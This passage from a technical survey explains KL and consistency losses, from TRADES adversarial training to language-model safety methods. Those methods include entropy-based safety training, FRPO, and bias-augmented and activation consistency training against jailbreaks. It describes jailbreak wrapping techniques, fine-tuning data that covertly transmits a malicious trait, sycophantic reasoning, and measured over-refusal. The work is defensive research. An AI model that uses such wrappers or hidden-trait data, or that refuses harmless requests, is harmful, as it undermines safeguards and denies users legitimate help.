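The drop in natural accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the digits are easier to classify.

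The robust accuracies above are upper estimates, because a stronger attack may find changes that a 20-step search misses. A leaderboard in Zhang and colleagues' code repository lists later attacks on the network with 84.92% natural accuracy. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced its robust accuracy from 56.61% to 53.08%, and the strongest attack on the list reduced it to 52.92%. These drops are modest for a defence from 2019. Some weaker attacks on the list leave the accuracy above 80%, so readers need to know which attack was used to interpret a robust accuracy.

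### The direction of KL and the clean prediction

The 2019 paper writes the consistency term as a cross-entropy and leaves its direction open. Its notation puts the prediction first and the target second, which would make the perturbed prediction the target, but it adds that the two can be exchanged. Later, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, specify KL(clean || perturbed), which is forward KL with the clean prediction as the anchor. They also note that the published code uses KL instead of cross-entropy for the inner search. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, use the same direction, as does the KL-based attack in the Torchattacks software library.

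The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the clean and perturbed predictions are close. With two classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.93 on the perturbed one, forward KL is 0.0034 and reverse KL is 0.0038. If the perturbed probability is 0.60, the two values are 0.33 and 0.56.

Unsupervised Data Augmentation and virtual adversarial training also differ from TRADES by applying a stop-gradient to the clean prediction, and this difference matters more for how much capability TRADES loses. In the TRADES pseudocode, the outer update takes the gradient of the whole loss, including through the clean prediction. The model can therefore reduce the divergence by becoming more confident about the perturbed image or less confident about the clean one.

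The example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 shows how large this effect is. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the image shows a cat. The model's score for each image is the log of the odds it gives to cat over dog, and the size of each push is the derivative of the loss with respect to that score.

| Loss term | Push on the perturbed score | Push on the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss on the clean image | none | up 0.05 |
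| Forward KL, gradient through both sides | up 0.35 | down 0.12 |
| Forward KL with a stop-gradient | up 0.35 | none |
| Reverse KL, gradient through both sides | up 0.61 | down 0.35 |

Even at β = 1, forward KL lowers the clean score more strongly than the label loss raises it. At β = 6, the downward push is 0.72 and the upward push is 0.05. The model becomes less sure of its correct answer on an unaltered picture of a cat.

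Using cross-entropy in place of KL would add the entropy of the anchor, a measure of its uncertainty, to the loss. Without a stop-gradient, the model can lower this term too, by making the clean prediction more certain. In the example, the push on the clean score becomes slightly upward, at 0.02. Helland and VanHoudnos treat the entropy term as redundant because the label loss also rewards confidence. That seems right for images on which the two predictions nearly agree, but doubtful for the image in the example.

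Lower confidence does not by itself reduce accuracy, since a cat image labeled "cat" with a probability of 0.70 still counts as correct. Accuracy falls when another class overtakes the right one, and the CIFAR-10 results don't make clear how many of these errors a stop-gradient would prevent. A stop-gradient also wouldn't completely isolate the clean prediction, because the same weights produce the predictions for both the clean and perturbed images.

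Helland and VanHoudnos trained a network with an extreme weight, β = 10,000, and it classified every image as "ship", much as the two-class classifier always outputs "positive".

### Why consistent data can increase the error

In the example with stripes, accuracy and robustness conflict because the perturbation changes the correct label. This is a poor explanation for the conflict on CIFAR-10, where a change of 8 brightness levels doesn't turn a cat into a dog. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, adding that people classify both the original and perturbed images correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Limited network size is also an unconvincing explanation, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. In the paper's experiments, the gap in natural accuracy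 between standard and adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew, which suggests that the cause is a shortage of data.

Their simplest example is a linear function of three features. Suppose the true function is y = x₁ + x₃, so its weights are (1, 0, 1), and the learner is trained on one example, (0, 0, 1), for which y is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1), which misses the first feature but correctly gives the second no weight.

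Now we add an altered version of the example, (1, 1, 0). The true function gives 1 here too, so the new data point contains no error. The weights on the first two features must add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 each, so the learner's new solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second wrong.

Which solution is better depends on how much the features vary in the test data. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of the first two features, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

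- λ₁ without the altered example
- 0.25 (λ₁ + λ₂) with it.

If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the altered example reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it increases the error from 1 to 2.75. The error increases whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

Adding a true constraint can make the learned function worse, even though it rules out only wrong functions. With too little data, many functions still satisfy the constraint and fit the data, and favoring small weights can lead to a worse one than training without the constraint would have. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the data determine all the weights, or if all features vary equally and independently, so that favoring small weights matches what the test measures.

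A deep network is not a linear function with minimal weights, so the proof doesn't establish that this happens on CIFAR-10. But it shows that a perturbation set can be free of label errors and still reduce accuracy. Checking that each alteration preserves the right answer is therefore necessary, but it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

### Robust self-training

The example also suggests a remedy. The original solution made small errors where they mattered most, so the robust model should stay close to its predictions on typical inputs. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness, does this in two stages:

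1. Train a standard model on the labelled images, with no perturbations, and use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
2. Train a new model on both sets, with a standard loss on the clean images and a robust loss, such as the one in TRADES, on perturbed ones.

The anchor is now a separately trained model that stays fixed during the second stage. If the new model becomes less accurate or less confident on clean images, the standard loss penalizes the change on both labelled and unlabelled images.

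In the linear example with λ₂ = 10, robust self-training finds the weights that best match the standard model's predictions on unlabelled data while giving each original example and its altered version the same prediction. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1) and give an error of 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard solution and 2.75 for the augmented one. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard model, and its robust error is no higher than its standard error.

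They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. The attack had 20 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
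| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with ordinary adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding robust self-training to TRADES raised natural accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 7.7. The extra images alone can't explain these gains, because robust consistency training used the same images and scored about 6.5 points lower than robust self-training with TRADES on both measures. Its natural accuracy was slightly lower than that of TRADES alone. Robust consistency training, an extension of virtual adversarial training, only penalized the model for changing its predictions on the extra images under attack. The images helped much more when the model also had to match a standard model's answers on them.

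Standard self-training on the same images reached 96.4%, so training for robustness with TRADES still lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The guarantee for linear regression doesn't fully hold for deep networks trained on a limited number of images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. These changes are far more visible than those in the TRADES experiments, but training against them did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A standard network scored 94.6% on unaltered images and 0.2% under the worst rotation and shift. Training on the worst of ten random alterations raised these figures to 95.0% and 73.9%, and robust self-training raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. The visible size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a network will lose when trained to resist it.

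### Other divergences

Picot and colleagues replaced KL with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are along a curved surface of distributions:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(p(y) q(y)) )

Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, it is symmetric and bounded. For similar predictions the choice hardly matters, because KL in either direction is then approximately d²/2.

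Picot and colleagues compared their loss with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using the same network and five runs per method. Their loss reached 85.98% natural accuracy and 51.45% under AutoAttack, against 85.84% and 50.47% for TRADES. It was about one point more robust at nearly equal natural accuracy, but another set of TRADES runs in the same paper reached 84.79% and 52.12%, which is less accurate and more robust than the new loss. The regularization weights also differed, at 12 for the new loss and 6 for TRADES. Since d² is about twice KL for similar predictions, the new loss penalized small disagreements about four times as strongly. The experiment doesn't show whether the shape of the divergence or its effective weight made the difference.

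In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) augment an image in two random ways, attack each version separately, and penalize the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. They add this penalty to an existing method such as TRADES. Because adversarial training makes models less confident, they sharpen both predictions before comparing them.

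With WRN-34-10, adding this term to TRADES raised natural accuracy from 85.05% to 87.71% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.17% to 51.94%. Those figures are from the end of training, when plain TRADES had already lost much of its robustness through overfitting. When Tack and colleagues instead compared the most robust checkpoint of each run, the term raised natural accuracy from 84.30% to 87.92%, but robust accuracy barely changed, from 53.02% to 53.11%.

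Much of that benefit may come from AutoAugment, a more varied set of image alterations that they introduced at the same time. They separated the two effects only for ordinary adversarial training, on a smaller network:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (100-step attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.57% | 44.86% |
| With AutoAugment | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| With AutoAugment and consistency between unattacked versions | 88.01% | 53.11% |
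| With AutoAugment and consistency between attacked versions | 86.45% | 56.38% |

AutoAugment accounts for about 10 points of the 11.5-point gain in robustness. The last two rows use the same Jensen-Shannon divergence and differ only in the inputs they compare. Consistency between unattacked versions favoured natural accuracy, while consistency between attacked versions favoured robustness. The choice of perturbations shifted the balance between the two more here than the change of divergence did in Picot and colleagues' matched comparison.

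*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) keeps the KL divergence but changes how its gradient acts on the two predictions, because part of the usual gradient disappears when one side has a stop-gradient. The revised loss set a record for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

### TRADES as a baseline

TRADES no longer achieves the best results, but *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes it as a common baseline. The paper also warns about gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial perturbations. TRADES resembles logit pairing, an earlier consistency method that researchers abandoned partly because of this problem. A high score under a gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless a more varied test, such as AutoAttack, confirms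 it.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, treat the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as established. Their method reduces the compute needed for adversarial training by using a single-step search, which can suddenly fail. When it does, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under the training attack rises. They tracked the KL term from TRADES as a possible warning sign, and it responded to the failure, but later than a measure they designed for the purpose, which compares the directions of successive gradients.

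## f-DPG and KL penalties: fitting a language model to a target distribution

TRADES and the methods before it compare one model's predictions for two versions of an input. Developers of language models more often compare the responses of the model in training with those of a frozen copy from before training, given the same input. A penalty on the KL divergence between them keeps the new model close to the old one. This is a common way to limit the damage that safety training does to other abilities, though the penalty doesn't by itself make a model ignore jailbreak text.

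The effect of a KL penalty is easiest to see through distribution matching, in which researchers specify a target distribution of responses and train the model to minimize its divergence from that target. No existing model has to produce the target distribution, but researchers must be able to calculate how likely any response should be relative to any other.

### The target behind a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning samples responses from a model, scores each one with a reward, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. With a KL penalty, it maximizes

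J = E[ r(y) ] − β KL( π || a )

Here π is the model in training, a is the starting model, r(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The average is over responses sampled from π. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) uses an earlier result that this objective is equivalent to a reverse KL divergence from a particular target. The derivation takes four steps.

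1. Writing out the KL divergence gives J = E[ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / a(y) ) ].
2. The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm: J = −β E[ ln( π(y) / ( a(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ].
3. The terms a(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, p(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Substituting p gives J = −β KL( π || p ) + β ln Z.

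Training can't change Z, which depends only on the starting model and the reward. Maximizing J therefore minimizes the reverse KL divergence KL(π || p), where p is the starting model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

Suppose the starting model responds to a wrapped harmful request with a short refusal 30% of the time, an explained refusal 30%, and a harmful answer 40%. The reward is 1 for either refusal and 0 for the harmful answer.

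| | Short refusal | Explained refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Target, β = 0.2 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

A weaker penalty moves the target further from the starting model, but the two refusals stay equally likely under the target because they have the same reward. A model that ends up giving only short refusals therefore does not match the target, even though it gets the full reward.

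The KL penalty can't correct a badly chosen reward. If refusing a harmless request also earns a reward of 1, and the starting model refuses such a request 4% of the time, the target distribution gives refusal a probability of 10% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.2.

### f-DPG

The derivation separates two choices that reinforcement learning makes together: the target and the divergence from it. Go and colleagues' method, f-DPG, keeps the target and lets researchers choose any f-divergence, a family defined by

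D_f( π || p ) = E[ f( π(y) / p(y) ) ], averaged over responses from p

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL. The family also includes Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

Researchers usually can't sample from the target, so Go and colleagues proved that the gradient can be calculated from the model's own samples:

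∇D_f( π || p ) = E[ f′( π(y) / p(y) ) ∇ ln π(y) ], averaged over responses from π

This has the same form as the gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning, with −f′ in place of the reward. Forward KL doesn't require a stored set of responses from the anchor, because the factor p(y)/π(y) corrects for sampling from the model instead.

The table shows this substitute reward, or pseudo-reward, for a response the model gives 100 times too rarely and for one it gives 100 times too often. The values are relative to the pseudo-reward when the model's probability matches the target's. The Jensen-Shannon values use the paper's definition, which is twice the usual one.

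| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | 100 times too rare | 100 times too common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | ln(p/π) | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | 0.5 or −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2 | +3.9 | −0.68 |

Forward KL gives a very large pseudo-reward to a response that the model produces too rarely, which makes training noisy when such responses appear in only a few samples. The pseudo-reward for reverse KL has no lower limit, so it can be very negative for a response that the target almost never gives. The pseudo-reward for Jensen-Shannon never falls below −0.69 and rises only slowly for responses that the model produces too rarely.

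### What the 2023 experiments found

Go and colleagues ran most of their tests on the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 117 million parameters. In one test, the reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's score between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The target therefore multiplied the starting model's probability for each text by the tenth power of the score. A text with a score of 0.5 got about a thousandth of the weight of a text with a score of 1.

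In this test, training with reverse KL, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, produced the highest sentiment scores but the least varied text. It came closest to the target as measured by reverse KL but did not reduce the other three divergences. Training with any of the other three reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

Another set of tests trained the model to include a particular word. The hardest was "Wikileaks", which appeared in about eight of every million texts from the starting model. The target made each text containing it about 125,000 times more likely than the starting model did. At the start of training, forward KL gives such a text a pseudo-reward of about 125,000, compared with about 11 for Jensen-Shannon. Averaged over the four words tested, forward KL did worse than every other usable divergence, even when the result was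 measured by forward KL. Reverse KL could not be used when the target gave zero probability to texts without the word, because the divergence was then infinite.

Other divergences did better or worse depending on the task. Reverse KL worked best for balancing male and female pronouns in biographies, though it apparently reduced variety. Total variation did poorly when the starting model was already close to the target, because its pseudo-reward jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 even when the model and target differ only slightly. For factual summaries written by T5, another language model, Jensen-Shannon came closer to the target than forward KL did.

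No divergence was best in every case. Reverse KL tended to match the desired property most strongly but with the least variety, while forward KL tended to give the weakest match and the most variety. Jensen-Shannon was a good compromise because no other divergence beat it on both measures in any comparison. In the sentiment test, the divergences ranked in much the same order with a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters.

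Some of the differences came from how training progressed rather than from the best solution under each divergence. When Go and colleagues used a target that the model could match exactly, training with reverse KL still sharply reduced the variety of the model's outputs at first, though it later recovered. A short training run could therefore end while the model's outputs are still much less varied than the target's.

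These experiments are a useful guide to how divergences behave but weak evidence about safety training. None of them measured refusals under attack, and "alignment" meant that the text had a property such as a certain sentiment or word. A loss of variety may also matter less for refusals than for ordinary answers.

Reverse KL doesn't always make a model less varied, either. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The curve spread over both peaks, putting probability on the unlikely values between them. They obtained a curve on one peak by giving less weight to the entropy term in

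KL( π || a ) = −H(π) + H(π, a)

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's distribution and H(π, a) is the cross-entropy between the two.

They then applied this change to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Reducing the weight on entropy from 1 to 0.9 made a Mistral 7B model's responses less varied, but its average score on school mathematics rose from 26.4% to 28.8%. The gain only slightly exceeds the two scores' reported margins of error, 1.8 and 2.3 points, but there is no sign that lower variety reduced ability.

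### Penalty strength in safety training

Recent studies have varied the strength of the penalty rather than the divergence it uses. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, did this for a method that trains a model to prefer its more confident responses. They had found that chat models are more confident in each token when refusing a jailbreak than when complying. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy averaged 0.48 per token for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones.

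The method samples four responses to each prompt and makes the ones with lower entropy more likely. It needs no safety labels or separate reward model. As with consistency training on unlabelled reviews, the model learns from its own confident outputs, so the method depends on those outputs being mostly right. A reverse KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Shen and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests in 20 jailbreak formats. They apparently compared penalty strengths on Llama 3.1 8B, since the results at β = 0.001 match that model's main results. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 84.3% of the attacks.

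| β | Attacks resisted | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | BIG-Bench Hard down 5.6 points, HumanEval down 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | BIG-Bench Hard 71.3, HumanEval 61.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | BIG-Bench Hard 71.6, HumanEval 61.3 |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Described as overly constrained |

The weakest penalty gave the best protection but noticeably reduced ability, while the strongest let more than 6% of attacks succeed. Results for penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 differ by less than one of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and by about 16 responses out of 2,000 in attacks resisted. The results therefore support a range of moderate penalties rather than 0.005 in particular.

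The sweep also doesn't measure over-refusal, which ability tests can miss. In a separate analysis, Shen and colleagues found that longer training made the model more conservative and caused it to refuse some benign questions, so they stopped training at 30 steps for their main results.

Stopping early is probably as important here as the penalty. At β = 0.01, the strongest penalty tested, an entropy gap of 0.68 gives a reweighting factor of exp(0.68/0.01), or about 3 × 10²⁹. This is only a rough guide, because the method rescales its rewards and the entropies change during training, but it suggests that the target would almost always favour the confident response at every strength tested. Over 30 steps, the penalty mainly affects how far the model moves towards that target.

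The researchers calculated the penalty on the safety training prompts, so it protected programming and reasoning skills only indirectly. Some adversarial training methods instead apply a KL penalty to a retain set of harmless prompts.

### Protecting safety while teaching a task

A KL penalty has a different use when a developer fine-tunes a safe model for a new task. The penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's safety, but it may make the task harder to learn.

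In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on training data that looked harmless but carried a hidden trait. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious, had it write number sequences, and removed visible signs of the instruction. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on up to 10,000 of these sequences. The copy learned the number task but also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

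The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55% | 99.87% |
| KL, strength 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% |
| KL, strength 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% |
| KL, strength 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% |
| Penalty on one trait direction | 6.45% | 99.88% |

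Raising the KL penalty from 0.5 to 5 removed most of the misaligned responses but reduced task accuracy by almost 12 points. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any change in the model's predictions, including changes that the new task requires.

The last row of the table shows a more selective penalty. Before fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues gave the model a fixed set of questions with safe and malicious candidate answers, under both malicious and neutral instructions. They built a weighted sum of the answers' log-probabilities that separated the two kinds of instruction. During fine-tuning, they measured this sum every five steps and penalized the model only when the sum left a narrow band around its starting value. The "direction" is a pattern in the probabilities of particular answers, not in the model's internal activations.

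This selective penalty reduced Qwen's capabilities much less, but its effect on misalignment varied widely across the three runs. The misaligned rate averaged 6.45%, with a standard deviation of 5.25 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach lowered task accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in tests where the hidden trait was a preference for an animal.

Choosing the right direction may also matter less than the main result suggests. In a test with a hidden preference for owls, ordinary fine-tuning led Qwen to mention owls in 15.4% of responses. The selective penalty reduced this to 2.0%, but a version built after shuffling the animal labels reduced it to 2.6%. A penalty on a random unrelated direction left it at 13.0%. Developers also need to know which trait to look for, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether longer training could circumvent the method. Some later work on refusals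 instead limits the divergence to certain tokens.

If the KL penalty is too weak, safety training can reduce the model's ability, and task training can reduce its safety. If the penalty is too strong, attacks still succeed after safety training, and the model learns the task poorly in task training. The penalty strengths in the two studies aren't comparable because the penalties are balanced against different training losses.

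The tradeoff was also steeper in the number task, likely in part because Llama already resisted most attacks before safety training and needed only a modest change. In the number task, Qwen had to learn a new set of predictions, and an ordinary KL penalty limited this learning as much as it limited the hidden trait.

### Safety that lasts through later fine-tuning

Many models are trained first for safety and then for a task. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave several Qwen2.5 and Mistral models safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics without a KL penalty. Safety fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions. At a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness began to collapse too.

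Their method, FRPO, tries to prepare for this during safety training. Instead of maximizing only the model's current average reward, it maximizes the lowest average reward among all models within a chosen KL distance. For a model π, the worst nearby model has the form

q(y) ∝ π(y) exp( −r(y) / λ )

This is the target from KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed. A smaller λ allows a larger shift towards low-reward responses. Treating λ as a fixed setting, FRPO maximizes

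−λ ln E[ exp( −r(y) / λ ) ] − β KL( π || a )

Suppose one model always earns a safety reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the value used in the main safety tests, the first term is 0.9 for the consistent model but only 0.45 for the other. FRPO therefore favours models that rarely give very unsafe responses, because later fine-tuning could make those responses more common.

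Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety after mathematics fine-tuning than models trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, even though they learned the task about as well. The fine-tuned Mistral models scored 56.2% on mathematics with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO also preserved more mathematical ability in a separate test, where models learned mathematics and then programming. Both methods reached 73.0% on mathematics before the programming data, but afterwards FRPO kept 64.5% at its best setting and GRPO kept 42.3%.

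Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL penalty during FRPO safety training, considering only strengths that preserved helpfulness and kept the model's responses about as varied as before. Within that range, a weaker penalty left the model safer after later fine-tuning. They attribute this to a strong penalty restricting the search to models close to the starting point, which may exclude those whose safety would survive further changes.

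They showed this only for FRPO, so it may not hold for ordinary reinforcement learning, and it doesn't support using a penalty so weak that helpfulness suffers. But Shen and colleagues compared penalty strengths immediately after safety training, and this result suggests that the best setting on that test may not be the best one for a model that other developers will fine-tune.

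## Gemini 2.5 Flash: training a model to ignore jailbreak text

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to treat a disguised request like a plain one. It fine-tunes the model to respond to a prompt wrapped in jailbreak text with the response it gave to the same prompt without that text. A KL penalty can preserve a model's refusals, but it doesn't teach the model this consistency.

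Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied BCT to jailbreaks in October 2025. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chat model from that year, BCT cut the attack success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The trained model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in two over-refusal tests, up from about 6%.

### Origins in biased reasoning

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed BCT for a different problem. Language models often write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If a user says the answer is probably B, the model tends to argue for B without mentioning the user's remark, so a reader can't tell what influenced the answer. This tendency to go along with a user's opinion is called sycophancy.

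The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions without hints and saved its reasoning. They then added a user's suggestion to each question and fine-tuned the model to give the saved reasoning anyway. The suggestion came in 64 paraphrases and pointed to a random answer, so it was sometimes right. This was meant to teach the model to ignore suggestions rather than contradict them. The training data contained 10,000 of these pairs and, as a retain set, 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own answers.

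Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. On question sets not used in training, this difference fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% for a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions. Averaged over eight kinds of bias absent from the training data, such as a mislabelled example in the prompt, it fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. But the model did not become more consistent across paraphrases of the same question, so it had not learned to be consistent in general.

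Accuracy on unaltered questions was about the same as the control's. The clearest decline was on tasks where the user asks for something that looks like a mistake, such as copying a sentence without correcting its errors. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, and the researchers suspect the model had learned to ignore instructions that seem misleading. The control scored 49.5%, so further fine-tuning of any kind probably explains part of the drop.

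In another run, BCT pairs made up only 2% of a larger training set, and the rest was ordinary instructions. Accuracy on the same tasks was 49.9%, about the control's level, and the kinds of bias not covered in training still fell by 34%, compared with 37% in the main experiment. This was early evidence that mixing in other data can reduce the accuracy lost to BCT while keeping most of its benefit.

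### The BCT loss as a forward KL divergence

Irpan and colleagues prepared their jailbreak training data and fine-tuned each model in four steps:

1. Sample the model's response to a harmful request on its own.
2. Add jailbreak text to the request and sample a response to the wrapped prompt.
3. Keep the pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one.
4. Fine-tune the model, in one pass over the data, to give the stored refusal when it receives the wrapped prompt.

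Let a(y) be the initial model's probability of giving response y to the clean prompt, and π(y) the trained model's probability of giving it to the wrapped prompt. For each stored response, BCT minimizes −ln π(y), as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also writes it. The average over responses sampled from a is

E[ −ln π(y) ] = −Σ a(y) ln a(y) + Σ a(y) ln( a(y) / π(y) ) = H(a) + KL( a || π )

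Training can't change the entropy H(a), so BCT minimizes forward KL, with the initial model's clean-prompt distribution as the anchor. Each stored response gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient if the researchers sample it at a temperature of 1. If they always took the most likely next word, the anchor would be a single response. BCT needs no explicit stop-gradient because the stored text is a constant.

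The filter in step 3 changes the anchor, because only refusals remain. The anchor is in effect a_R, the clean-prompt distribution restricted to refusals, and the divergence splits into two parts:

KL( a_R || π ) = −ln π(R) + KL( a_R || π_R )

Here π(R) is the trained model's total probability of refusing the wrapped prompt, and π_R is its distribution over refusals when it refuses. The term −ln π(R) falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse, and the remaining divergence measures how much the wording of its refusals differs from the anchor's.

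The loss can still be higher for the safer model after filtering removes harmful answers from the anchor. In the first section's example, the anchor gave a short refusal 50% of the time, an explained refusal 45%, and a harmful answer 5%. Without the harmful answers, the two refusals have probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. Model A gives a harmful answer only 3% of the time, but its loss is 1.00, of which 0.97 comes from wording because it nearly always uses the short refusal. The loss is 0.51 for Model B, which gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, and almost all of that comes from failing to refuse.

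### Activation consistency training

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches internal activations instead of words. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers that every layer updates. Researchers call the running result the residual stream. If h(t, l, x) is its value at token t after layer l for prompt x, the ACT loss is

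L = E[ ‖ h_θ(t, l, wrapped) − sg( h_init(t, l, clean) ) ‖² ]

The average is over layers and matching tokens, θ denotes the weights being trained, and sg is a stop-gradient. The anchor comes from the model's initial weights, so it stays fixed during training. ACT uses only prompts, so it needs no stored responses.

The clean and wrapped prompts have different lengths, so the researchers had to choose which tokens to compare. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically, so they used only the longest run of tokens that appears at the end of both prompts. If the jailbreak text comes before the request, this shared suffix contains the whole request. In the Quora role-play from the first section, a reminder to stay in character follows the request, so the two prompts share only the closing tokens. ACT still made jailbreaks that end this way succeed less often.

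Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching. They recorded a model's activations on a clean prompt, then used them to replace its activations on the wrapped prompt. This simulates an ACT loss of zero. On MMLU questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with only layer 20 patched, and 86% with every layer patched.

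Training with ACT achieved less than half of this gain, with the same model avoiding the suggested answer 64.0% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because ACT constrains activations only on the suffix. The model can still use the unconstrained activations on the wrapper when it writes its response.

Gautam and colleagues later tried other internal targets and other threats.

### The jailbreak experiment

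The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set. Irpan and colleagues wrapped them in role-plays, added prefixes and suffixes, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode off, and four Gemma models. After filtering, each model had between 830 and 1,330 training pairs, depending on how readily it refused.

The researchers compared BCT and ACT with two baselines. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer its refusal of the clean prompt over its harmful answer to the wrapped prompt. The other baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each method, they tried several learning rates and chose the run with the highest harmonic mean of safety on HarmBench and helpfulness on OR-Bench.

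The final tests used other data. ClearHarm contains unambiguously harmful requests, which the researchers wrapped in a mix of familiar and new jailbreaks. WildguardTest contains jailbreak attempts labelled by people. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
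|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
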